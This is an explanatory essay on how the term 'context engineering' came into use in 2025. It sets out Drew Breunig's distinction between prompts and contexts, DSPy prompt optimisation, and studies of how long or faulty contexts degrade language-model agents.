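# Drew Breunig's case for the term "context engineering"

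## How "context engineering" came into use in 2025

Context engineering is the work of choosing, arranging and maintaining the text a language model reads while it does a task. Software usually does most of this work by following rules a developer wrote. The name spread among developers in June 2025, after Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, and Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, both said they preferred it to the older "prompt engineering". In the same weeks, the technology writer Drew Breunig published several posts on how the text a model reads can cause it to make mistakes, and in July he gave a talk defending the new name.

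### What a model reads at each step

A language model takes in text and continues it. It works in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. What it learned in training is stored in numbers called weights, which ordinary use does not change. Anything specific to the current task, such as who is asking, what they want, or what happened five minutes ago, therefore has to be supplied as text. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. According to Moda Labs' *Context Engineering vs. Prompt Engineering*, which surveys the debate over the two terms, windows held 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in 2022 and 2023. By June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could take a million. Breunig (2025) observed in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*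 that this is enough to hold the whole of *Infinite Jest* "with plenty of room to spare".

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Dex Horthy, who builds tools for developers, describes this with a programming term in *12 Factor Agents* (2025), calling models "stateless functions" that turn inputs into outputs. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the program around the model resends the earlier messages with each new one.

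A person using a chatbot supplies much of the context that matters. They write a request (the prompt), read the answer, and decide what to type next. If the conversation goes wrong, they can rephrase or open a new chat. In its narrow sense, prompt engineering means designing the instructions in such a request. People still argue about how much else the term covers.

An agent works differently, because nobody needs to read the intermediate answers. It is a model run in a loop, and Horthy sets out the steps:

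1. The model reads the context and outputs its next step in a structured form, such as a request to run a particular tool.
2. Ordinary code runs the tool.
3. The code appends the result to the context.
4. The model reads the whole thing again, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs that it has finished.

The harness is the software that assembles the context, runs the tools and controls the loop. In one of Horthy's examples, someone asks an agent over a workplace chat to deploy the latest version of a program. The model calls the deployment tool, but the deployment service cannot be reached, so the code adds an error message to the context. The model then asks a person for help, and the person's reply is added too. By this point the original request is a small part of the context, much of which no human typed. The context also has to hold the tool definitions, which describe what each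 tool does and how to call it, and perhaps passages that the software found in a document collection (developers call this retrieval, or RAG).

Breunig built the same small web-research agent in half a dozen ways, some with popular frameworks and one with almost no framework. He concluded that the frameworks are "essentially just prompt assemblers", as he said in Chroma's *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering* (2025). Apart from the model, agents differ largely in what goes into their prompts.

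### Who used the phrase first

The term "context engineering" was in use before June 2025. In January 2023 the prompt engineer Riley Goodside divided prompt engineering into "context engineering", which meant selecting and preparing relevant material for a task, and "prompt programming", which meant writing clear instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced the remark on his blog. Goodside was thinking of search applications such as Perplexity, where both matter a lot. Two years later, several people would instead describe prompt engineering as part of context engineering.

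Horthy came to the phrase through work on agents. *12 Factor Agents* is a guide for people who want to release model-based software to paying customers, and its third principle, "Own your context window", includes the sentence "Everything is context engineering". He included instructions, retrieved documents, past tool calls and their results, memory from related conversations, and directions about the output format, but not anything that involves retraining the model or adjusting its settings. In Chroma's *Dex Horthy on Agents and Context Engineering* (2025), he dated the guide to around 3 April and recalled that Jeff Huber, of the database company Chroma, posted the words "context engineering" about two weeks later. Huber, who was interviewing him, could not remember whether he had copied Horthy or come up with the phrase independently, and neither seemed to care much.

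In mid-June Walden Yan published an essay, "Don't Build Multi-Agents", at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. His main complaint was that splitting a job among several agents makes it hard to give each one the context it needs. Yan described prompt engineering as writing a task in the ideal form for a chatbot, and context engineering as doing this automatically in a system whose inputs keep changing. He called context engineering "effectively the #1 job of engineers building AI agents", and LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* reproduced the passage within days. On 15 June Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, credited Cognition with coining the term.

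Manning's *Context Engineering*, a book for developers, is therefore wrong to credit Lütke with coining the term on 19 June 2025. Yan had used it at least days earlier, Horthy months earlier and Goodside more than two years earlier. But Lütke's use was the first to set off a general argument about what to call the work.

### The second half of June

Sources give different dates for Lütke's post. Moda Labs and the Manning book give 19 June, while a copy of the post in *“Context Engineering” > “Prompt Engineering”* (2025) is dated 18 June. Both are right, depending on the time zone. The post's ID number on X encodes the time of posting, 03:01 UTC on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in North America.

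Lütke wrote that he preferred the new term because it describes "the core skill", which he defined as the art of providing all the context a model would need for the task to be "plausibly solvable". By this definition, someone with the skill checks whether the model has the necessary facts, and Lütke did not mention wording.

Breunig has written about machine learning since at least 2016. He now runs Cmpnd, a company he cofounded that works on DSPy, a framework for building applications on language models, and he is editing *The Context Engineering Handbook* for O'Reilly. In the Chroma interview, he said that most writing about AI was either hype built on demos or research papers that few people can get through, and that he wanted to write about it "kind of as normal technology". An appendix to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 got him started on context. It described an agent that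 played Pokémon, and Google's team reported that the agent's play suffered long before the million-token window was full.

In his post of 22 June, which readers generally call "How Long Contexts Fail", Breunig responded to the hope that a big enough window would let developers put in everything and leave the rest to the model. He named four ways a context can go bad and argued that agents are most affected, since they collect material from many sources and carry a long history. The post does not use the phrase "context engineering".

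The next day Harrison Chase, the chief executive of LangChain, defined context engineering in *The rise of "context engineering"* (Chase, 2025) as building "dynamic systems" that give a model the right information and tools, in the right format, so that it can "plausibly accomplish the task". He was deliberately echoing Lütke, whom he credited along with Yan and Ankur Goyal. Chase reasoned that an agent fails either because the model is not good enough or because nobody gave it what it needed, and that the second cause accounts for a growing share of failures as models improve. He treated prompt engineering as a subset of context engineering, though he thought core instructions were a bit of both. He also said that the idea was not new and that agent builders had been doing it "for the past year or two". LangChain sells tools for context engineering, and much of the post explains how they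 help, so Chase had a commercial reason to want the term to catch on. That does not make his admission that the idea was not new less credible, since the admission was, if anything, against his interest.

Karpathy's endorsement followed on 25 June, with a different argument from Lütke's. He wrote that people associate prompts with "short task descriptions you'd give an LLM in your day ...", whereas the work in "every industrial-strength LLM app" is "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step". That information might include task descriptions, worked examples, retrieved passages, images and other media, tools, the history so far, and compacted versions of material too long to keep. He also wrote that a model performs below its best when it has too little information or has it in the wrong form, and that too much may raise costs and lower performance. He called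 this work a science because there are many parts to get right, and an art because it takes some intuition for how models behave.

In a less-quoted part of his post, Karpathy called context engineering "just one small piece" of a thick layer of software that coordinates individual calls to models. An application must also break problems into steps, send each call to a suitable model, let users check the results, and handle security and testing. He objected to the dismissive label "ChatGPT wrapper", meaning a product that supposedly adds nothing to the underlying model, at least as much as to the term "prompt engineering".

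Breunig responded the same day in *Prompts vs. Context* (Breunig, 2025), quoting Karpathy with approval. He added that he had "*nothing* to do with starting the debate" and that the timing of his own post was "a happy coincidence". But he recognised the shift in vocabulary. While drafting "How Long Contexts Fail", he had more than once replaced "prompt" with "context", and he suspected that many developers had reached the same point at about the same time.

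Two days later, on 27 June, Willison (2025) gave a third reason, based on how people interpret names. He had defended "prompt engineering" in the past, hoping the phrase would convey how hard it is to construct reliable prompts. Instead, most people who encountered it guessed that it was "a laughably pretentious term for typing things into a chatbot". Willison thinks the guessed definition is the one that sticks, whatever the experts intended. He expected people's guesses about "context engineering" to be much closer to its intended meaning.

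These reasons are independent. Karpathy's holds only if everyday requests really differ from what goes on inside a large application. Willison's would hold even if the two terms covered exactly the same work, as long as outsiders misread one term more badly than the other.

### How Breunig found his readers

Breunig had put more research than usual into the 22 June post and thought it was unusually solid, so the response disappointed him. "I published it and kind of nothing happened", he told Chroma. He recalled talking with Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, about how hard it is to bring realism to people who are excited about AI. Potts's advice, which Breunig at first took as a joke, was that one could always wait a couple of months for Karpathy to say it.

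In this case the wait was three days. By Breunig's account, people went looking for anything substantial on context engineering after Karpathy's post, and Willison and someone else pointed them to his articles as the only framework available. Breunig was recalling this half a year later, and "nothing happened" is a harsh description of the response to a post that had been up only since Sunday. But the surviving evidence fits his account. On 29 June, Willison (2025) recommended Breunig's work in *How to Fix Your Context*, a note on the follow-up article of the same name, and listed the four failures from the first article. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, Willison praised the two articles again and described them as coinciding with the buzzword but "actually unrelated to that meme". His comment independently supports Breunig's claim that he did not start the debate.

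Breunig was also surprised by his audience. He had written for people who build applications, but about half the feedback came from people who used coding agents and found that his posts explained what was going wrong in their sessions. By late July, when he gave the talk that became *Why “Context Engineering” Matters* (Breunig, 2025), he could say that Karpathy had "knighted" the term, but he also had to answer critics who called it one more piece of marketing.

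### Anthropic adopts the term

In June, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of a research system in which a lead agent hands out tasks to other agents. The agents summarised finished stages and stored plans outside the context window before it filled up. LangChain remarked at the time that the account never used the phrase "context engineering", though it dealt with the same problem at several points.

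Anthropic took up the phrase on 29 September 2025 in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, calling context engineering "the natural progression of prompt engineering". The article defines prompt engineering as methods for writing and organising a model's instructions, and context engineering as strategies for selecting and maintaining the best set of tokens while the model runs, including everything in the context window besides the instructions. Anthropic describes writing a prompt as a discrete task, whereas the selection is repeated each time the software passes input to the model.

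Anthropic's stated reason is that context is a finite resource. In the standard design of language models, every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairs, and doubling the context quadruples the number of pairs the model has to handle. The company advised looking for the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely. For long jobs it recommended three techniques: summarising a conversation that nears the limit and restarting from the summary, having the agent keep notes in a file, and giving side tasks to separate agents that work in their own windows and often report back in 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

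The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*, made this sound more like a contest than it was. The outlet's summer headline about Lütke and Karpathy had also presented one term as beating the other, but that was fair because both men had said they preferred the new term. Anthropic had described a progression from prompt engineering to context engineering, and its article still gives advice on how to write a good prompt.

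## How Breunig tells a context from a prompt

Breunig set out the difference in a table, with five points under "Prompts" and five under "Contexts". He described a prompt as "a one-off request" that is "conversational", and a context as "an evolving instruction" that is "programmatic". In his one-line description of the post, he adds that prompts are disposable and meant for chatbots, while people curate contexts for applications.

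The post also gives a rule that is easier to apply than the table: "When prompts are part of software, they're context." If someone pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot and asks whether it concerns billing, refunds or something else, that question is a prompt. If a developer puts the same question into a program that sorts every incoming complaint, it becomes context by Breunig's rule. The distinction depends on how the text is used, not on its length or wording.

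Breunig has consistently said that he isn't ranking one above the other. The post calls the two "just *different*". Two days later, Breunig (2025) told his newsletter's readers in *Context for Apps, Prompts for Chat* that the terms "aren't exclusive". In his July talk, he explained how they diverged. Prompt engineering began with honing exchanges of one or two turns, and developers who went on to build agents drifted away from the marketers, executives and other non-technical people who had worked out their own strategies for chatbots. Breunig said this "with love for marketers". He was leaving them the term "prompt engineering" in roughly the sense outsiders already gave it, which Willison (2025) had complained about, but he didn't find the activity laughable. Critics dispute that prompt engineering was ever that narrow.

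### Three editors

Breunig gave a fuller reason for the new term in an October 2025 interview, O'Reilly's *Context Engineering with Drew Breunig*. He said "prompt" was a natural word when a developer programmed a model with one turn of conversation, or maybe two, even if the developer included some examples or retrieved passages. With an agent, the user adds requests to the context, the harness adds and removes material, and the model's own output becomes part of its next input. He expects the model's share of these changes to grow.

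He also dislikes human-sounding words for language models, and he counts "prompt" among them because it "involves agency". The word suggests that a person is doing the prompting, so it poorly describes an error message that a program appended at step 30.

One of Breunig's examples in the interview suggests that the division between chat and applications is less tidy than the newsletter's title implies. He asked ChatGPT for a statue of a man thinking and used his browser's developer tools to inspect the data going back and forth. OpenAI's software had passed his request to another model, which expanded it into a paragraph about weathered stone, a pedestal and Rodin. Below the paragraph, instructions to generate the image and then say nothing were repeated nine times, some of them in capitals. ChatGPT is both a chatbot and an application. Its user writes a prompt, and its model receives a context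 that contains some version of that prompt. Breunig's terms therefore work better as names for these two texts than for two kinds of product.

### The request as a share of the context

The figures below are invented, but they show what the model might read at a late step of an agent's work.

| Part of the context | Tokens | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions | 1,500 | 2.4% |
| Tool definitions | 9,000 | 14.4% |
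| Documents | 12,000 | 19.2% |
| History | 40,000 | 64.0% |
| The user's request | 40 | 0.06% |
| Total | 62,540 | 100% |

Someone who tries to improve this agent by rewording the request can change only 40 tokens. Almost everything else in the context depends on software decisions: which tools to offer, which documents to retrieve, and how much history to keep.

The proportions vary a lot in practice. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* estimated, from character counts, that system prompts made up 69% of the input tokens in its customers' calls in March 2026. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that an application sends with every call, and Datadog's figure includes policies and guidance on tools. The corresponding parts of the invented example come to about 17%, because it describes a late step with a long history, whereas Datadog added up calls of every kind. (Datadog also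 uses "prompt" for everything the model reads, so Breunig's usage is far from universal, even in a report that recommends context engineering.)

A request's share of the tokens doesn't measure its influence. If the 40-token request changes from "list the failed orders" to "refund the failed orders", more than 99.9% of the context stays the same, but the agent should do something entirely different. A model gives some tokens more weight than others, and a short instruction can, up to a point, outweigh a lot of other text.

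An experiment by Carolina Camassa and Derek Shiller gives some idea of where that point lies. According to Breunig's *The State of Context Engineering* (2026), they instructed models to translate every question into Russian, then filled the chat history with between one and 50 turns in which the answers were in French, asked a new question and recorded which language the model used. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, followed the instruction less than half the time after only a few French turns. Claude Opus 4.6 kept following it for many more, but its compliance also began to drop. Breunig concedes that the set-up is "a little contrived". Still, it shows that the influence of the same instruction depends on the model and on the rest of the context, neither of which can be seen from a token count.

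### What he has against hand-written prompts

A couple of weeks before the argument over names, Breunig made a separate complaint about prompts that is easy to mistake for an attack on prompt engineering. In *Why Applications & Pipelines Should Use DSPy*, Breunig (2025) objected to the long prompts that developers write by hand and leave in their code. He exempted the questions people type into ChatGPT or Claude.

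He granted that such prompts are quick to write, that anyone can read them, and that a domain expert who can't program can contribute directly. But they grow, and as an example he took the prompt that OpenAI used to get its best GPT-4.1 score on a test of software repairs and sorted its paragraphs by function. Only 1% of it defined the task, while 19% was instructions to reason step by step and 32% was formatting instructions. He thought the prompt was great but also "frustratingly opaque".

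In a 2026 talk described by the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Breunig used the term "prompt debt" for the problems that build up as a prompt is patched. His made-up example starts as a short instruction for sorting support tickets. A few weeks later it includes a line in capitals saying that refund requests are not billing, the same rule in other words, and a final plea to the model not to make the mistake. Each patch makes the next change riskier, because a new line may break something that an old line had fixed. Colleagues can't tell why the odd lines are there, so they leave them alone, and the team comes to depend on one "prompt magician", as Breunig put it in the O'Reilly interview. Because the prompt's author tested the patches on one model, they may fail on the next. Breunig told Chroma that a developer who hand-builds a prompt has "essentially overfit it to the model".

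Breunig thinks teams stay on old models because they can't face rebuilding their prompts. Datadog's figures give this some support. GPT-4o was still the most common model in its customers' traces in March 2026, although OpenAI had retired it from ChatGPT. Breunig's explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show why teams kept the model, and a team might also keep an old model because it still works well enough for them.

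### Letting a program find the wording

His remedy is DSPy, the framework his company works on. In the June 2025 talk he demonstrated it on a problem from the Overture Maps Foundation, which merges lists of shops, restaurants and other places from several companies: do two records describe the same place? It went like this:

1. He declared the task in code, as a "signature". Two places go in, each with a name and an address, and a true-or-false match comes out, with a confidence level.
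2. He chose a "module", which is a strategy for turning the signature into a prompt. The simplest one requests the answer directly, and another has the model reason first. DSPy writes the prompt, including the formatting instructions, and extracts the answer from the reply.
3. He labelled over 1,000 pairs of records by hand as matches or misses. This took about an hour, including building a small web page to do it on.
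4. He wrote a metric, a function that scores each answer. Here it only checks whether the answer agrees with the label.
5. He ran an optimiser called MIPROv2. It runs the program on labelled pairs to collect examples, has a language model draft many candidate instructions from them, tests the candidates in small batches, and recombines the best until one wins.

His one-sentence instruction grew into a prompt of about 700 tokens, with advice about abbreviations and accents, plus a few worked examples. The score of Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, rose from 60.7% to 82%. He then reran the process for two other small models in less than an hour and got 91% and 95%. He doesn't mention in the talk holding back any pairs for a final test, so part of the improvement may be specific to the pairs he labelled. The reruns support his main point better than the scores do, because the signature, labels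 and metric carried over to each new model and only the prompt had to change.

This automates prompt engineering without eliminating it, since the optimiser still searches for better words and examples, and MIPROv2 gives the drafting model a collection of prompting tips. Breunig's favourite oddity, from MLOps Community's *The Winchester Mystery House Problem in AI Development* (2026), is a task for which the best prompt kept ending in "good luck", though nobody knows why that helped.

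People using a prompt optimiser still have to decide what a good answer is. Willison objected to an earlier article on optimisers because it told readers to "just" develop a scoring metric, which he considered one of the hardest problems in the field. The metric is trivial for matching places, but a tactful reply to an angry customer is harder to score, so the optimiser moves much of the difficulty from the wording to the scoring. In Every's *I've Stopped Writing Prompts*, a prompt engineer who now relies on DSPy recommends it to anyone with less time or experience, but can still beat it "if I try hard enough".

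A newer optimiser, Flex, can rewrite the program's code as well as its prompt. In the MLOps Community interview, Breunig gave results for a similar place-matching task. The unoptimised program was right 90% of the time and cost a dollar per thousand records. Optimising only the prompt raised accuracy to 92.5%, but the longer prompt increased the cost to almost three dollars. Flex moved three quarters of the comparisons into ordinary code that calls no model, and reached 95% for less than a dollar. Breunig helps maintain DSPy and has built a company around it, so these are a vendor's figures for a task that suits the product. He doesn't recommend it for everything, and says he still types prompts into Claude Code.

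### Where a system prompt belongs

The system prompt is the obvious test of Breunig's distinction between a prompt and a context. A person usually chooses every word of it, and it is called a prompt, but software sends it thousands of times to a model whose replies the writer may never see.

A system prompt is context by Breunig's own rule, and he calls it that in *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (2026), a study written with Srihari Sriraman: "This context is present in every call to the model". System prompts also fit the right-hand side of his table. Claude Code's system prompt grows and shrinks as new models arrive, though it has grown over the long run, and many harnesses assemble theirs from snippets to suit the task.

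Yet the system prompts are written using familiar prompt engineering. Breunig and Sriraman compared six coding agents and found repeated instructions, stern warnings and capitals, such as Cursor's order to "DEFAULT TO PARALLEL" when calling tools. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026), an offshoot of the same project, describes newcomers guessing what forgotten patches were for. Mason's *Arbiter* (2026) treats system prompts as software that lacks the usual tests. Mason searched three of them for instructions that interfere with one another and reports 152 findings.

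The wording of the instructions matters, too. Breunig and Sriraman gave Opus 4.5 the same programming problems in the same harness, once with Claude Code's system prompt and once with that of OpenAI's Codex. With Codex's prompt, the agent read the documentation thoroughly and then implemented its solution once. With Claude Code's, it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. The test shows that different instructions can change how an agent works. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that the system prompt determines whether an agent performs as well as its model allows, because every combination solved every problem in the subset they used.

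So a system prompt is context because of how the software uses it, and writing one is prompt engineering. These claims are consistent if "context" means everything a model reads and "prompt" means a part that somebody wrote. They conflict only if the table is read strictly, so that every text must go in one column or the other. Breunig doesn't keep to that reading. Two days after saying that prompts in software are context, he wrote in his newsletter about "prompts in your code", and in 2026 he gave his talk on "prompt debt".

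His account has also shifted. In the O'Reilly interview he called prompting chatbots "a different field". By October 2026 he was placing prompt engineering, context engineering and the newer "harness engineering" (designing the software around the model) on a single timeline from 2023 to 2026, and telling his audience that "the job is the same". On this timeline, a person first picks the words and examples for a single call, then a system fills the context window automatically, and then more of that work moves from model calls into ordinary code.

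## Does the content of the context window decide reliability?

The four failures in Breunig's post of 22 June 2025 are poisoning, distraction, confusion and clash. The studies he cited show that a model's results can change a lot when only the text around the request changes. They give weaker support to the four categories, which overlap. He also misread some of the figures, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the studies.

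### Errors and long histories

Breunig's examples of poisoning and distraction both come from an AI agent playing Pokémon. In March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue on a public stream. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, discusses the run.

Poisoning happens when an error gets into the context and the model keeps referring back to it. The Pokémon agent's context included a summary of the game and a set of goals. A mistake about the game's state could end up in both, where nothing marked it as a mistake. Google's team wrote that such errors could take "a very long time to undo", and that the agent might fixate on goals it could never reach.

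By Breunig's definition, distraction occurs when a context grows so long that the model relies on it too heavily and neglects what it learned in training. Once the context grew "significantly beyond 100k tokens", the Pokémon agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Breunig quoted that figure in June, but he told O'Reilly in October and Chroma in December that the trouble began at about 200,000 tokens. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, though Google's team gave the lower one for the repetition.

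Google's team called this observation anecdotal. It concerns one agent, and Zhang kept changing that agent's harness during the first run. The agent also won the game, in 813 hours. A second run, with the finished harness and a later version of the model, took half as long.

Citing a study from the software company Databricks, Breunig put the "distraction ceiling" much lower for smaller models, at around 32,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. In that study, *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024) asked 20 models questions, supplied retrieved passages, and varied the total length from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most of the open models improved at first and then declined, with Llama declining after 32,000 tokens. But the best commercial models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept improving up to about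 100,000, which Breunig didn't mention. At greater lengths, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on copyright grounds and a model called DBRX summarised the passages instead of answering the question, neither of which looks much like an agent stuck in its own history.

### Too many tools, and instructions in pieces

Confusion means that the model gives a worse answer because it uses irrelevant material. Breunig's main example is tool definitions. He cites a Berkeley leaderboard on which every model did worse with several tools than with one, and all of them sometimes called a tool irrelevant to the question.

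His most striking case is a test on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In *Less is More*, Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues (2024) asked it to plot image captions from the UK in autumn 2009. It failed to choose the right tool when given 46 but succeeded when given 19, although both sets fitted in its context window. Breunig wrote in *How to Fix Your Context* that the model "fails a benchmark", but this was a single query. He also wrote that automatic tool selection improved the model's performance by 44%, but the researchers had reported 44.2% as the success rate. Their wider tests, with 230 queries from each of two benchmarks, do favour fewer tools for most of the small models they tried. They didn't test large models, which Breunig thought were getting better at ignoring superfluous material.

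Clash is a contradiction between parts of the context. Breunig illustrates it with a study from Microsoft and Salesforce. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, started from 600 complete instructions, such as a school problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. They cut each instruction into pieces and tested 15 models in three conditions:

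- The model received the original instruction.
- The model received all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model replied each time.

With the list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by an average of 39%. Breunig reported that the score of OpenAI's o3 "dropped from 98.1 to 64.1", but these numbers are the percentages of its original performance that o3 kept with the list and in the conversation, respectively.

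This is the best evidence in Breunig's post, because the user supplied the same facts in each condition. Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to answer before they had all the facts, and then relied on those early answers, which stayed in the context. Having the user repeat everything in one last message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well short of the 93.0 it had reached with the original instruction. A complete and correct request didn't cancel out what was already in the context. The models mostly lost reliability, as their best runs got 16% worse while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

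Breunig classifies the study as an example of clash but then writes that the explanation is "Context Confusion". The study fits poisoning at least as well, since a wrong early answer stays in the context and the model keeps using it. He gave O'Reilly a clearer example of clash, in which a developer tells the model to reply only in the data format JSON while the tool definitions are in another format, XML. The four names are useful for diagnosing a failed run, but no experiment Breunig cites separates the failures they describe.

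### Six remedies

Breunig published his remedies four days after he published his list of failures. He links tool loadout to confusion and summarisation to distraction. The other pairings in the table follow from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | What it involves | Main failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Adding only the relevant passages | Distraction, confusion |
| Tool loadout | Offering only the tools the task needs | Confusion, clash |
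| Quarantine | Giving each subtask its own context | Distraction, confusion |
| Pruning | Deleting what the task doesn't need | Confusion, clash, poisoning |
| Summarisation | Replacing a long history with a short account | Distraction |
| Offloading | Keeping notes outside the context | Distraction |

Pruning helps against poisoning only if something detects the error. Summarisation may even preserve the error, since the Pokémon agent's summary was one of the places where its mistakes ended up.

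Much of the evidence for the remedies comes from companies describing their own systems. Anthropic reported that a lead agent with helpers, each in its own context, beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. It also reported gains of up to 54% from a scratchpad tool, but it had paired the tool with a prompt written for the domain, so the g
ains can't all be credited to the scratchpad. Breunig himself tested pruning by giving a small program called Provence the Wikipedia article on Alameda, California, and asking about ways of leaving the town. It cut 95% of the text and kept the part he needed.

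In 2025 Breunig had trouble finding real examples of tool loadouts. A year later, *Manage Your Agent's Loadout with Dr. Skill* (Breunig, 2026) described a company's agent that loaded more than 600 "skills", or packaged instructions for particular jobs. Colleagues had written them, and the agent loaded them all by default without alerting the developer. Breunig says this was "silently degrading the context", though he doesn't measure the harm. His own agent, Hermes, came with nearly 100 skills and kept choosing the wrong one for taking notes. Deleting the built-in note-taking skill helped but didn't fully solve the problem, so he wrote a program that checks an agent's skills and tools for duplicates, overlaps and other faults.

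### Length on its own, and newer models

Longer contexts often come with harder tasks, so for Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), Kelly Hong and two colleagues kept the task the same and varied the amount of other text, testing 18 models at eight lengths. Performance fell with length in every experiment, even when the models only had to reproduce a series of repeated words. Adding one decoy to the text lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. For example, when a question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one decoy gave advice from a college professor. Chroma sells retrieval software, so the finding suits its business, but it also released the code for repeating the tests.

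How much a longer context hurts accuracy depends on the task. Researchers at Adobe hid a sentence such as "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" in a long text and asked which character had been to Dresden. Lee (2025) reports in *Context rot* that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% with a short text to 70% at 32,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 88% to 30%. Leng and colleagues had found that both models were still improving at about 100,000 tokens, probably because the extra text in their test often contained the answer, while the extra text in Adobe's was irrelevant.

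These figures don't carry over to the models of late 2026. In June 2026, *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* still called accumulated context "actively harmful", but cited Chroma's 2025 report as the evidence. The paper also reports that a single coding session routinely runs to millions of tokens and well over a hundred turns, and that harnesses compress the history either when the window is nearly full or at fixed intervals. An agent that takes more steps has more chances to go wrong, so *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) treats the number of steps and the length of the context as separate possible causes of an agent's decline.

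Camassa and Shiller's translation test included a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a long history made even that model less likely to follow a plain instruction.

Other 2026 research concerns the instruction files, often named AGENTS.md, in which developers describe a project to a coding agent. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents real programming tasks with no file, with a file generated by the agent, or (for 138 of the tasks) with a file written by the project's developers. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

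The files changed what the agents did but didn't make them succeed noticeably more often. The agents followed the instructions, explored and tested more, and cost over 20% more to run. Success meant passing the tests, which may not measure whether an agent followed a project's conventions, and the researchers recommend using the files mainly for such requirements. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also compares loading the whole file every time with retrieving selected material, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both studies under null or conflicting results. Some harnesses already load less. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven systems, describes several that add a subfolder's instruction file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder.

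False information in the context still causes trouble. PostHog, an analytics company, told its coding agents in a file that every change had to go through a merge queue, a system that combines changes in order. A couple of days later it paused the queue and forgot to update the file. For 21 hours its agents worked from a wrong instruction. One engineer's change was stuck for ten hours, and another engineer spent 45 minutes finding the cause. The queue's status was set on GitHub, not in the code, so a more capable model would also have been misled unless it checked there.

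### Where wording and format matter

Breunig gave a good counterexample to the idea that a model only needs the right information. A friend switched a working pipeline to a new model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. The model was supposed to be excellent at using tools, but everything failed. The program asked for the final answer in a Markdown box, and Breunig suggested asking for XML instead. With that one change, he said in the O'Reilly interview, the pipeline "passed every test".

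The model had the same facts before and after. Breunig calls the problem "fighting the weights," meaning that the instructions or examples in the context conflict with habits the model acquired in training. He thought it might be a fifth kind of failure, almost the reverse of distraction, in which the context influences the model too much and its training too little. He describes only one pipeline and gives no numbers, but anyone who has watched a model ignore a formatting instruction will find the claim easy to believe.

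The wording of its instructions may have helped the Pokémon agent, too. Google's team thought it plausible that telling the agent to act as a player completely new to the game had reduced its hallucinations.

Prompt optimisers provide firmer measurements. *GEPA* (2025) presents an optimiser that has a language model reflect on trial runs in ordinary language and revise the prompt accordingly. The paper compares it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights. Over six tasks, GEPA did 6% better on average and up to 20% better, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs. It also beat MIPROv2, the optimiser Breunig had used to match places, by over 10%. Changing the prompt can therefore improve results more than changing the model's weights, at least on these tasks. But the gains don't show what better phrasing achieves by itself, because GEPA also adds information to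 the prompt, in the form of general rules it has learned about the task.

Breunig doesn't disagree with any of this, and in the O'Reilly interview he advised teams to use GEPA through DSPy. Wording and format are also part of the context, which makes the claim about context hard to dispute. A model's output depends on its weights, its context and some randomness, so a developer who can't change the weights can change little besides the context. The more interesting claim is that choosing and maintaining the material usually matters more than phrasing the instructions, but none of these experiments compared the two.

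### Whether better models remove the need

If a new model ignores irrelevant tools, detects contradictions and corrects its own mistakes, much careful work on the context may be wasted. Databricks' results from 2024 already suggested this, as the strongest models handled context lengths at which most others failed.

Lee doubts that this kind of progress can continue indefinitely, because the computing a model needs grows with the square of the context's length. He suspects that context engineering can only mitigate this problem, and that reasoning well over much longer contexts may require a different model design.

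Breunig's answer has focused more on people than on models. In the December 2025 interview with Chroma, Jeff Huber asked him whether the "bitter lesson" would apply to context engineering. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist, used the phrase for his observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake hand-built ones. Breunig didn't think it would apply. Even if a GPT-8 could handle any problem in five years, he argued, developers would still have to describe what they wanted, consistently and in enough detail. They would also still break tasks into parts, because this would help them control and check the system even if the model no longer needed it.

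That is a good argument for specifications and tests, but less obviously one for managing tokens. Some of what he and Huber said in the same conversation supports the opposite view. Breunig's web-research agents performed "roughly the same", including the one with almost no framework, which he attributed to companies training models to use tools. Huber had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to draft personalised emails to his company's users from a user list and the product's analytics, and had corrected nothing.

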